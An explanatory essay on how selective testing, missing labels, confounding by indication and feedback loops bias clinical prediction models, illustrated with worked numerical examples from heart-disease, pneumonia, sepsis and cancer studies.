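Suppose 1,000 patients have a heart scan. Of these, 100 have diseased arteries, and the scan is positive in 70 of them. It is also positive in 100 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors then order angiography, an X-ray of the arteries that shows who has the disease, for 90% of patients with a positive scan but only 10% of those with a negative one. Angiography confirms disease in 63 patients with a positive scan and 3 with a negative one, so the scan's sensitivity appears to be 95% (63 of 66) when it is actually 70%. Its specificity appears to be 47% when it is actually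 89%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also describes overestimated sensitivity and underestimated specificity when doctors verify only positive results.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a standard correction, which assumes that unverified patients are ill at the same rate as verified patients with the same scan result. In the example, 3 of the 83 patients who had angiography after a negative scan were ill, so the analyst would expect 30 of the 830 patients with a negative scan to be ill, which brings the sensitivity back to 70%. But the correction can depend on very few people. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* discusses a study of a swab test for cervical cancer in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The corrected sensitivity was 100%, but it would have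 been 70% if the swab had missed a single verified case.

This bias used to be very common in heart research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. Its effect on the results may be moderate. An earlier pooled analysis of one type of heart scan included the biased studies and estimated a sensitivity of 88%. *Diagnostic performance of stress myocardial perfusion imaging for coronary artery disease* excluded them and estimated 83%, though with much less precision. Doctors still verify selectively. In *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, 71% of hospital patients who tested positive for blood in their stool had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those who tested negative.

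Repeating a test more often in some patients than in others can introduce the same bias. Emergency doctors use the HEART score to rate a patient's risk of a serious heart problem. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* explains that patients with a high score usually have their troponin measured several times, and each measurement is another chance of a positive result. Patients with a low score may have only one measurement, so doctors are less likely to discover that the score was wrong.

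### Counting untested patients as negative, or leaving them out

Developers usually either count untested patients as negative or train only on tested ones. Chang and colleagues list several models for sepsis and hospital-acquired infections that count untested patients as negative, and explain that a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small share who get tested. There is also a medical argument for counting untested patients as negative. If doctors almost never test a certain kind of patient, they may well be right, since few people with a sprained ankle need a heart test. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose accepting experts' judgement in cases where they nearly all agree, but acknowledge that this would be unsafe if the experts shared a misconception. Doctors could plausibly share one about atypical heart attacks.

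The alternative is to leave untested patients out. This table applies both methods to the 2,000 patients above. In the first two rows, testing is unrelated to illness within each group. In the last two, doctors test the same number of people but notice signs that aren't in the data, so they test 190 of the 200 patients with typical heart attacks and 25 of the 50 with atypical ones.

| Patients | True risk | Untested counted as negative | Tested patients only |
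|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, testing unrelated to illness | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Atypical, testing unrelated to illness | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Typical, doctors pick out the ill | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| Atypical, doctors pick out the ill | 5% | 2.5% | 25% |

Counting untested patients as negative always underestimates the risk here, especially for atypical patients. Excluding untested patients gives the right answer as long as testing is unrelated to illness, though the estimate for atypical patients is based on only five heart attacks. When doctors are more likely to test patients who are ill, excluding the untested overestimates the risk for atypical patients fivefold and makes it look higher than the risk for typical patients. Doctors test an atypical patient only when something else worries them, so the few they test are unusually likely to be ill.

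Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, compared the two methods on simulated patients, whose true health they knew. In the main setting, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and the group with half as much illness was twice as likely to be tested. The model trained with untested patients counted as negative had a median AUROC of 0.657, and the model trained only on tested patients had 0.815. When the researchers varied how illness depended on the patients' features, the tested-only model's score fell to 0.623 in the worst case. The simulated doctors chose whom to test using only patients' features and group, both of which were in the data. This favours the tested-only method, because it resembles the top half of the table more than the bottom half.

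Selective labels also distort the evaluation of a finished model. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model with a true sensitivity of 75%. Its measured sensitivity was 63% when the known outcomes came mostly from patients who were hard to classify, and 85% when they came mostly from easy ones. They then simulated models that advise doctors to skip blood tests with predictable results. When doctors follow this advice, only the tests with the least predictable results are done. Measured on those tests, the models' AUROC was up to 20% too low, so a hospital might withdraw a model that was working as intended.

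### Inferring risk in patients nobody tested

Mullainathan and Obermeyer needed a way to judge doctors' decisions without assuming that their own model was right. The definitive test for a blocked heart artery is cardiac catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. Doctors ordered at least one of these tests after 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had a blockage treated with a stent (a small metal tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

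Their model could use 16,405 variables known at the start of the visit. It ranked risk well among tested patients, with positive results in 1% of the lowest-risk tenth and 55% of the highest-risk tenth. Its estimates for high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested were much less believable. They implied 2,738 positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors had found among the tested patients in the same data. One reason is that doctors had information the model lacked, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs for patients who had one, the estimated risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

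Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to sort untested patients into groups by estimated risk. They then counted the deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage in each group in the 30 days after the visit. Emergency guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%. The rate for all untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. But the rate was 15.6% in the group with the highest estimated risk, which contained 0.15% of the untested patients, and 6.8% in the next group, which contained 0.75%.

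Doctors seem not to have suspected heart trouble in some of these patients, rather than recognising the danger and considering them too frail to treat. To check this, the researchers looked at untested patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give to anyone they suspect of heart trouble. Of those with the highest estimated risk, 4.3% had an event within 30 days.

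The study's most direct evidence comes from comparing hospital shifts, since some shifts tested more patients than others and patients don't choose who is on duty when they fall ill. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of roughly a third. Across all patients, more testing had no detectable effect on survival. The comparison assumes that similar patients arrive on every shift and that the staff affect survival only through testing. Patients' estimated risk varied slightly between shifts, but their age, sex and income did not differ significantly.

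Estimates of how many more patients doctors should have tested range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number they did test. The shift comparison also can't show whether a test would help patients whom no shift would test. Apart from deaths, the researchers could count an event only if the patient returned to the same health system. If the man with nausea survived his collapse and stayed with the other hospital, the researchers would have missed him too.

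### ECG models that ranked untested patients backwards

A model with fewer inputs can fail more seriously. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, November 2026) studies models that use only the ECG to predict *acute coronary syndrome* (ACS), a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. ACS includes heart attacks, many of which produce a recognisable ECG pattern. It also includes unstable angina, in which blood flow falls without detectable damage to the muscle, and the ECG can look normal.

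The researchers further trained three existing ECG models on patients who had undergone catheterization at an American hospital, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models achieved an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers then applied them to 65,854 emergency visits that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. No test result could show which of these patients had ACS, so the researchers used death or a major heart problem within 30 days as a substitute. The AUROC was between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than guessing, because patients who later had one of these events tended to get *lower* scores than those who didn't.

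Selective testing can cause such a reversal when some cases of a disease are invisible to the model. A patient with a normal ECG usually has a catheterization only if something else alarms the doctor, such as persistent pain or raised troponin. Many of the tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore ill, and a model trained on them learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease.

Schubert and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation where the ECG could not reveal 70% of cases. We calculate from their settings that the true risk is 35% for patients with the most reassuring ECG and 56% for those with the most worrying one. Among tested patients, these risks are 75% and 56%, while among untested patients they are 14% and 56%. A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would therefore rank patients backwards. In the simulation, such a model had an AUROC of 0.38 for untested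 patients. The AUROC fell below 0.5 only when testing was strongly selective and more than about 35% to 40% of cases were invisible on the ECG.

Giving more weight to patients whose ECGs made testing unlikely left the AUROC at 0.38, because the doctors had also acted on information outside the ECG. Weights that accounted for this information raised the AUROC to 0.64, but an analyst in a real hospital wouldn't have it. Training only on the visible cases also raised the AUROC to 0.64.

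The researchers tried that last approach on real patients, using ECGs from a Chinese hospital dataset in which every patient had undergone angiography. They trained a separate model for each type of ACS and applied it to the untested American patients. The model for heart attacks caused by a completely blocked artery predicted adverse events with an AUROC of 0.71. Events occurred in 2.7% of the lowest-scoring tenth of patients and 30.5% of the highest-scoring tenth. The unstable angina model had an AUROC of 0.31, and the event rate fell from 34.3% in its lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in its highest. A model trained on all types of ACS together had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing.

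The unstable angina result could also come from that model's negative training cases, about 23% of which were patients with heart attacks. The model could have learned that ECG signs of a heart attack count against unstable angina, which would give high-risk patients low scores even if doctors tested everyone. In fact, it also ranked the *catheterized* American patients backwards for adverse events, with an AUROC of 0.40. The three models trained on stents and bypasses don't have this problem, but they may have a related one. A catheterized patient with no blockage to treat may have heart failure and a very abnormal ECG. A model that learned to score such ECGs low would also give low scores to untested patients with heart failure, many of whom are in danger.

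The substitute outcome is also rough, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge, because these events can happen for reasons other than missed ACS. The rate among their untested patients was 12.7%, far above the 1.1% in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, which excluded people aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis. The simulation shows that selective testing can reverse a ranking, and the hospital results fit that explanation but don't rule out the others.

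A reversal is also not inevitable. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, untested patients with higher estimated risks had more adverse events. Their model used symptoms, medical history and earlier laboratory results, and it was also trained on adverse events among untested patients.

### Rare cases and average loss

The man with nausea had a common disease and was mislabelled. A patient with a rare disease can have little influence on a model even when correctly labelled, because training minimises the average loss over all patients.

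*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) opens with a healthy 23-year-old woman whose lungs failed after she took an antibiotic for acne. Her doctors suspected an extremely rare drug reaction. The hospital's AI warning system, trained mostly on lung failure from sepsis, pneumonia and injury, never raised an alert. The researchers use the term *average patient fallacy* for a bias towards common cases that makes a model worse at rare but critical ones.

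Suppose a model estimates the risk of dangerous heart disease in 10,000 emergency patients. The true risk is 2% for 9,900 of them and 50% for the other 100, who have a rare condition. Doctors test everyone, so all 248 positive labels are correct. If nothing in the data distinguishes the 100 from the rest, the model minimizes its average loss by estimating about 2.5% for everyone.

But if the data do distinguish them, a flexible model with enough examples will learn both 2% and 50%, because improving the estimate for the 100 doesn't make the estimate for the others worse. In the paper's lung cancer example, about 70% of patients with certain mutations in the EGFR gene respond to a targeted drug, compared with 10% of unselected patients. Without the mutation test, no weighting would enable a model to predict which patients will benefit.

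Rarity does harm when the model is too simple to treat the groups separately or has too few examples to learn from. Rarity also gives developers little reason to fix the problem. If 1 patient in 10,000 had the rare condition, correcting the estimate for that patient from 2% to 50% would reduce the average log loss by about 0.13%, which a developer comparing two models could dismiss as noise.

Azhir and colleagues make a stronger mathematical claim, which is wrong as a general rule. During training, each group's errors push on the model's parameters, and in their formula the push from rare cases is always a small fraction of the push from common ones. But training settles where the two pushes cancel out, which requires them to be equally strong.

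The measures they propose don't depend on this formula. The *Rare Case Performance Gap* is the model's performance on common cases minus its performance on rare ones. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), Massachusetts General Hospital's web summary of the work, gives the example of a model that is 95% accurate on typical cases and 60% accurate on rare ones, a gap of 35 points. The *Rare-Case Calibration Error* measures how far the model's confidence in rare cases differs from how often it is right. To decide which conditions to monitor, the researchers divide a score for clinical importance by the prevalence and suggest a threshold of 100. But they don't define a scale for the score. A disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 would pass with any score above 0.01, so the threshold may exclude very little.

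Reporting the gap would still be better than reporting a single overall figure. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* warns that a high average can hide a model's failure in some of a hospital's patients. But a gap for rare cases will often be imprecise. If a test set has 10 patients with a disease and the model finds 7 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 35% to 93%. The gap also leaves out cases that nobody recognised, as the published sensitivities for drug reactions do.

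### What reweighting can and can't do

Azhir and colleagues also want developers to give rare, serious cases more weight in the loss. Suppose each of the 100 rare patients in the example above counts 20 times as much. If the model can't tell the groups apart, its estimate for everyone rises from 2.5% to 10.1%. A hospital that investigates every patient with an estimated risk above 5% would go from investigating nobody to investigating all 10,000, with 9,752 false alarms.

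Azhir and colleagues foresee this and call it a "reverse" average patient fallacy. They propose increasing the weight on rare cases only as long as performance on common ones stays above a fixed baseline. This would rule out the result above, though it would leave the 100 patients no better off. Someone must also choose the weights, and the researchers admit that no calculation can settle how much a rare heart condition should count. They want committees of clinicians, patients, economists and ethicists to decide and to publish their reasons.

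Weighting rare patients more heavily makes the model's estimates for them worse when their labels are wrong. Suppose doctors tested none of the 100 rare patients and the developer labeled them all negative, although 50 were sick. The data would contain 198 positive labels, all from common patients, and the model would estimate a risk of 2.0% for everyone. Giving the rare patients 20 times the weight would lower that estimate to 1.7%, because the 50 false negatives would gain as much weight as the 50 true ones. *Focal loss*, a common technique that concentrates training on cases the model gets wrong, has a similar weakness, since a sick patient with a negative label looks like a case the model got wrong.

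Leaving out the untested patients doesn't solve this either. Analysts often weight each tested patient by one divided by the chance of being tested, so that a patient with a 10% chance stands in for ten similar people. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there is no one to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a model can then only extrapolate from other kinds of patients, which may give the wrong answer. The only way to learn how often such patients are ill is to test some of them or follow what happens to them.

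### Rare diseases without a code of their own

A rare disease with no diagnosis code of its own can disappear from the data even after a doctor has diagnosed it. Giant cell myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, can resemble a heart attack and cause rapid heart failure, and patients quickly need drugs that suppress the immune system. The American version of ICD-10 puts it under the code for isolated myocarditis (I40.1), together with myocarditis of unknown cause.

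Suppose a group of hospitals has 400 patients with this code, 20 of whom have the giant cell form. If 60% of those 20 and 5% of the other 380 die or need a transplant, the overall risk is 7.8%. A model given only the code will predict that risk for all 400, underestimating the risk to the giant cell patients almost eightfold. Doctors tested and diagnosed these patients correctly, so the error doesn't come from missing tests or wrong diagnoses. Reweighting can't fix it, because the codes don't show which 20 patients should count for more. A developer would have to find them in biopsy reports or notes.

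Shared codes also make it harder to measure how models perform on rare diseases, since an evaluation based on codes can't count those diseases separately. Published accuracy figures often cover a broader or more common condition. For example, Azhir and colleagues cite an eye-screening system that detected 87.2% of cases of more-than-mild diabetic eye disease. This figure doesn't show how often the system would detect retinal vasculitis, a rare inflammation that can also threaten sight and needs different treatment. Azhir and colleagues argue from clinical examples like this one and don't measure how often current models miss rare diseases.

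Language models may make different errors from models trained on hospital records. Although the 2026 clinicians' guide described earlier predicts that they will be weaker on rare diseases, a language model could have learned more about giant cell myocarditis than a risk predictor trained on 20 patients with a shared code. Journals publish case reports because the cases are unusual, so a disease that one hospital sees twice in a decade may have hundreds of published descriptions. Published reports would help the model less with the man with nausea, since nobody who treated him knew there was a case to report.

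## Treatments not given and reasons not written down

Even when a patient's diagnosis is right and the codes are accurate, the record contains only the outcome that followed the care he received. A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened to him under a different decision. No hospital can record it, because a patient who goes to intensive care can't also stay on the ward. A doctor choosing between the two would want to know the patient's risk under each.

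Suppose 20% of patients in group A would die without intensive care and 8% die with it, and doctors always send them there. Patients in group B stay on an ordinary ward, where 11% die, and intensive care would lower that to 9%. A model trained on the records learns a risk of 8% for A and 11% for B, which is correct under the hospital's current practice. But if beds run short and a manager gives them to the patients with the highest predicted risk, beds move from A to B. For every 100 beds moved, 12 more patients die in A and 2 fewer die in B. The records contain no patient from A who went without intensive care, so they can't show how many would die without it, and adding more patients treated the same way wouldn't change that.

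To estimate the missing outcome, an analyst needs comparable patients whom doctors treated differently, but doctors usually have reasons for such differences. Suppose a drug lowers mortality from 40% to 25% in severely ill patients and from 5% to 3% in mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 900 of 1,000 severely ill patients and 100 of 1,000 mildly ill ones. Of the 1,000 patients who take it, 228 die, compared with 85 of the 1,000 who don't, so the drug appears to nearly triple mortality even though it lowers it in both groups. This is *confounding by indication*, in which the reason for giving the treatment also affects the outcome.

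An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can compare equally ill patients and get the right answer. But as Weisenthal (2025) points out in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, she can't confirm from the data alone that she has every reason doctors had for giving or withholding the drug. And if doctors had given it to all 1,000 severely ill patients, she would have no untreated ones to compare them with, however detailed their records were.

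### Asthma and pneumonia

In the best-known case, researchers on an American project in the mid-1990s wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. But another system, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

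Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their mortality fell below the average. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the care that kept them alive. The team assumed that the neural network had learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They rejected the network anyway because they couldn't see what else it had learned. For example, it might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors treated them aggressively. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

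In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. It was more accurate than logistic regression, and a doctor could inspect and edit the effect of each feature. The model again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. They suggested deleting the asthma effect or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the record can't show how far to raise it, because that depends on how many deaths the treatment prevented.

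The researchers also didn't measure how much of the pattern came from intensive care. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, the doctors suggested another possible contributor, that people with asthma watch their breathing closely and seek help sooner. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* gives some reason to take other explanations seriously. Among intensive-care patients with severe sepsis, 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Everyone in that study was in intensive care, so admission can't account for the gap. However, the disease was different, and these raw figures aren't adjusted for other differences between the groups. The explanation matters because the harm from sending asthma patients home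 depends on how much hospital care contributes to their survival.

### How developers handle earlier treatment

Developers train most prediction models on data from both treated and untreated patients. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) find that each of the usual methods for handling this can mislead a doctor who is choosing a treatment.

One method is to include the treatment as a feature. PREDICT, a model built on data from more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and one of its features is whether the patient takes blood pressure medicine. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medicine and has certain blood pressure and cholesterol readings, the estimate is 15%. If her doctor changes only the entry for the medicine, to show that she doesn't take it, the estimate drops to 11%. This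 doesn't mean she should stop taking it. People who take the medicine tend to have had high blood pressure for years, and the model has no feature for an earlier diagnosis of it.

Another approach is to train only on untreated people. This would again give about 11% for the same woman, because the estimate would come from people healthy enough not to need the tablets. Training only on treated people has the opposite limitation. A review covered 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, even though the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide which new patients should start it.

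Developers can also ignore treatment. QRISK3, which British family doctors use to decide whether to offer statins, estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers didn't account for people who started statins during those ten years. Suppose a patient's risk without statins is 11%, statins cut it by a quarter, and half of the similar patients in the data started them early on. Because those patients were treated, the model would estimate his risk at 9.6%, and a doctor who offers statins at 10% or above would not offer them to him.

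Adjusting for a consequence of an exposure can also hide part of the exposure's effect. A British study of more than 17 million adults adjusted for lung disease and other factors, and found that smokers had a lower risk of dying from Covid-19. Smoking causes lung disease, so the adjustment probably removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The researchers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to protect vulnerable people.

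Sometimes the outcome a model predicts includes a treatment. Some Covid-19 models predicted "death or intensive care" as a single outcome. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that such a model gives high scores both to patients in danger of dying and to those doctors had already chosen for intensive care. A hospital that used the score to allocate beds would partly be repeating its earlier choices.

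Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, think this kind of criticism can go too far. They reject the claim that any non-causal model "may be futile at best", because a prediction model is meant to estimate the chance of an outcome, not the effect of changing something. That defence works for a model used to plan staffing or to tell a family what usually happens to such patients under normal care. It works less well for QRISK3 or the pneumonia models, which were built to guide a treatment decision. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state the treatment conditions under which a prediction holds, for example "the risk if this person does not start a statin", and to build the model to estimate that risk.

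### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model's predictions can look better after a hospital starts using it, even when it harms patients. A hospital that watches only for failing predictions could therefore miss the harm. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and continues radiotherapy only for the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps.

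In an invented example, a hospital has 500 patients with slow tumours and 500 with fast ones. With or without radiotherapy, 60% of the patients with slow tumours survive six months. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. While everyone is treated, the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the hospital stops giving radiotherapy for fast tumours, 100 more patients die within six months, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

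Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. Whether a rise is good news depends on whose treatment changed:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | Whose care changes | A rise in AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Poor prognosis, who lose treatment | Harm |
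| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Good prognosis, who gain treatment | Benefit |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Low risk, who lose treatment | Benefit |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | High risk, who gain treatment | Harm |

A fall in AUROC means the reverse in each row. In the last row, for instance, a model that directs an effective drug to high-risk patients brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's, which lowers its AUROC. The model is saving lives, but a hospital that monitors only the AUROC might switch it off.

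The proof assumes that the model sorts patients by a single yes-or-no feature, that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals seldom meet all of these conditions, and the researchers offer the table only for judging models that hospitals adopted without proper testing. But the harm can occur with an ordinary drug. If a treatment helps both groups and everyone used to receive it, giving it only to patients with a good prognosis always harms the others and never lowers the AUROC. Doctors reason this way when a treatment is scarce or burdensome. In small cell lung cancer, some prognostic scores are meant specifically to prevent overtreatment of patients who are likely to do badly.

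Calibration is more informative. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive, but only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model stays well calibrated after doctors start using it only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Poor calibration after adoption can therefore mean that the model harmed patients or that it helped them, and good calibration can mean that it was useless. They add that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. An earlier paper, *From algorithms to action*, criticises the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models on similar grounds.

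*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%, so this patient and others like him don't get it and die. When the developer retrains the model on the new records, the predicted survival falls to 0%. The prediction now matches the data, which removes the mismatch that could have warned of a problem. ECMO could then improve for years without anyone learning that such patients might survive on it.

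The opposite loop starts when a model's warning leads to successful treatment. For example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon develop dangerously low blood pressure, doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the blood pressure holds. The warning then counts as a false alarm. As in the asthma example, treatment makes the patient look low-risk, but here the hospital's own software prompted the treatment. If 40% of such patients would deteriorate without treatment and 15% do with it, a retrained model learns a risk of 15% and may stop raising the alert.

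### Treatment policies learned from records

Some developers train software to recommend treatments directly. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, by maximising a reward such as survival. A chess program can learn by trying bad moves and losing, but nobody can let a program experiment freely on patients, so medical versions learn *offline*, from decisions clinicians have already made.

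The best-known example is the AI Clinician of 2018, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis patients in intensive care. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) presents it as showing that reinforcement learning can produce useful recommendations from intensive-care data. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that models of this type could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. A gain that large is hard to verify from records, because the patients in them received the treatments their doctors chose, not those the model would have chosen.

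The usual solution is the weighting described earlier for selectively tested patients, applied to those who happened to receive what the policy recommends. In Weisenthal's notation, the expected result of a new policy π is

E[U × π(t | z) / π₀(t | z)],

where U is how well things turned out for the patient, t is the treatment received, z is everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and π₀ is the probability that clinicians gave that treatment. Suppose they gave a low dose of fluids to 20 of 1,000 similar patients, and the new policy always gives it. Each of those 20 counts 50 times and the other 980 don't count at all. If 2 of the 20 died, the estimated mortality is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If clinicians never gave the low dose, there is again no one to weight.

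Sepsis treatment also involves a series of decisions. If a stay has ten decisions and clinicians have an independent 50% chance of matching the policy on each, only about 1 stay in 1,000 follows it throughout, or about 20 in a database of 20,000 stays.

A program looking for the best option also tends to choose rare ones. If three patients received an unusual dose and all survived, that dose has a perfect record, but a true survival rate of 80% would produce the same result about half the time. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma. A policy that maximises estimated value tends towards treatments that can't be verified from the records, while one that imitates clinicians stays close to the evidence but only reproduces what they already do. Confounding by indication adds to the difficulty,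 because doctors give the most vasopressors to the sickest patients. Unless the data describe the severity of illness well, a policy could learn to withhold these drugs.

Developers therefore restrict the program. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) says they must prevent it from assigning values to actions that don't appear in the data, and describes a method designed to do so. The restriction makes sense, but it can rule out a better treatment along with the dangerous ones. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) notes that an action lacks support in the data when clinicians rarely took it, "which does not make it unsafe".

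*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) warns that delayed charting, documentation mistakes and coding practices can also make the recorded treatment differ from the one the patient received. If a nurse gives a vasopressor at ten and charts it at noon, after it has worked, the data show the drug being given to a patient whose blood pressure was already normal.

Language models mostly imitate the text they are trained on. Weisenthal considers one trained to read the first part of a doctor's note and write the treatment plan. It would learn what doctors usually prescribe, whether or not their patients did well. If doctors in some community prescribed statins only according to cholesterol levels, the model would too, and whether patients later had heart attacks would not affect its advice. Imitation can still pass on good evidence if the doctors relied on it. Developers also train chatbots on users'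 ratings, but users may be satisfied with advice about statins that doesn't prevent heart attacks. Weisenthal suggests adding outcomes from follow-up notes, which would bring back the problem of comparing patients whom doctors treated differently for unrecorded reasons.

### Reasons for not treating

Four women with high cholesterol have no statin prescription, and they look the same in the structured data. One declined a statin after a long conversation. Another was prescribed one years ago at a different clinic and stopped taking it because her muscles hurt. The third has advanced cancer and a few months to live, so her doctor saw no point in starting one. The fourth woman's doctor forgot to prescribe one.

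Software that searches for missed care would flag all four and be right about one. A model that imitates prescribing would learn that women like these don't take statins, and would leave the fourth untreated. Discussing sepsis alerts, Yang and colleagues warn that the lack of a recorded clinical judgement doesn't show that nobody made one, and the same applies here. Watchful waiting, in which a doctor decides to monitor a condition before treating it, can look identical to neglect in the record. Stopping a drug may leave even less trace than not starting one, since the drug can stay on the medication list, as it did for the woman who halved her cholesterol pills.

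Missing reasons also distort estimates of a drug's effect. Suppose a drug has no effect on survival, and 5% of the 1,000 people who take it die within a year. Another 1,000 people don't take it, including 100 whose doctors withheld it because the patients were already dying. If 80 of those 100 die, along with 5% of the other 900, mortality among the untreated is 12.5%. The drug then appears to prevent 60% of deaths. An analyst who could see why it was withheld would leave out the 100 and find no difference in mortality.

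Decisions to limit life support have the largest effect, because death usually follows. Suppose 100 patients have the same severe brain injury. Doctors withdraw life support from 80, all of whom die, and continue it for 20, of whom 5 survive. The records show 95% mortality, and a model trained on them would predict that the next patient with this injury is very unlikely to survive. If the 80 had been like the 20, 20 of them would have lived with continued support. That estimate is probably too high, since doctors tend to continue life support when they see some hope, but the true number can't be calculated from the records.

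*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. For example, doctors who expect a patient to die next week may withdraw support, and the patient, who would have died next week anyway, dies today. Both kinds prevent doctors from learning whether the prediction was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes that, when training a model, developers give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. They would need to know which deaths followed a decision to stop treatment, and ideally why the doctors made it.

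Data standards can record this information. In FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health records, a hospital can mark a procedure or dose as "not done" and attach a reason, and a doctor can enter an instruction not to give a drug. The American version of ICD-10 has codes for treatment that did not go ahead because of a contraindication or the patient's decision, and one for a do-not-resuscitate order.

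Even if a record has a field for why a treatment wasn't given, staff may leave it empty, and someone must first create an entry for that treatment. A nurse who withholds a scheduled dose can mark the existing order as not done, but a doctor who decides against starting a drug has no order to mark and would have to open a form to record her decision. She has more reason to do so when someone is checking. Some American quality measures don't count a missing treatment against a doctor who documents an accepted reason, which probably makes the recorded reasons more complete for those treatments than for others. It may also encourage doctors to choose an accepted reason whether or not it was the real one.

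A reason for not treating is more likely to appear in the note's free text, but the filmed ward rounds showed that notes often leave out minor points, including reasoning spoken aloud. The overall omission rate covers many kinds of minor points, so the rate for reasons not to treat could be higher or lower. The overall rate also excludes reasons the surgeon never voiced.

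## Negative trials, published success and what language models repeat

Health records leave out many of the reasons behind doctors' decisions. Language models train mostly on published text, which has different gaps. After a trial ends, someone decides whether to write it up, which result to put first and how to word the conclusion, and these decisions tend to favour treatments that worked. *Publication bias* is the tendency for positive results to be published more often, sooner or in more favourable terms than negative ones.

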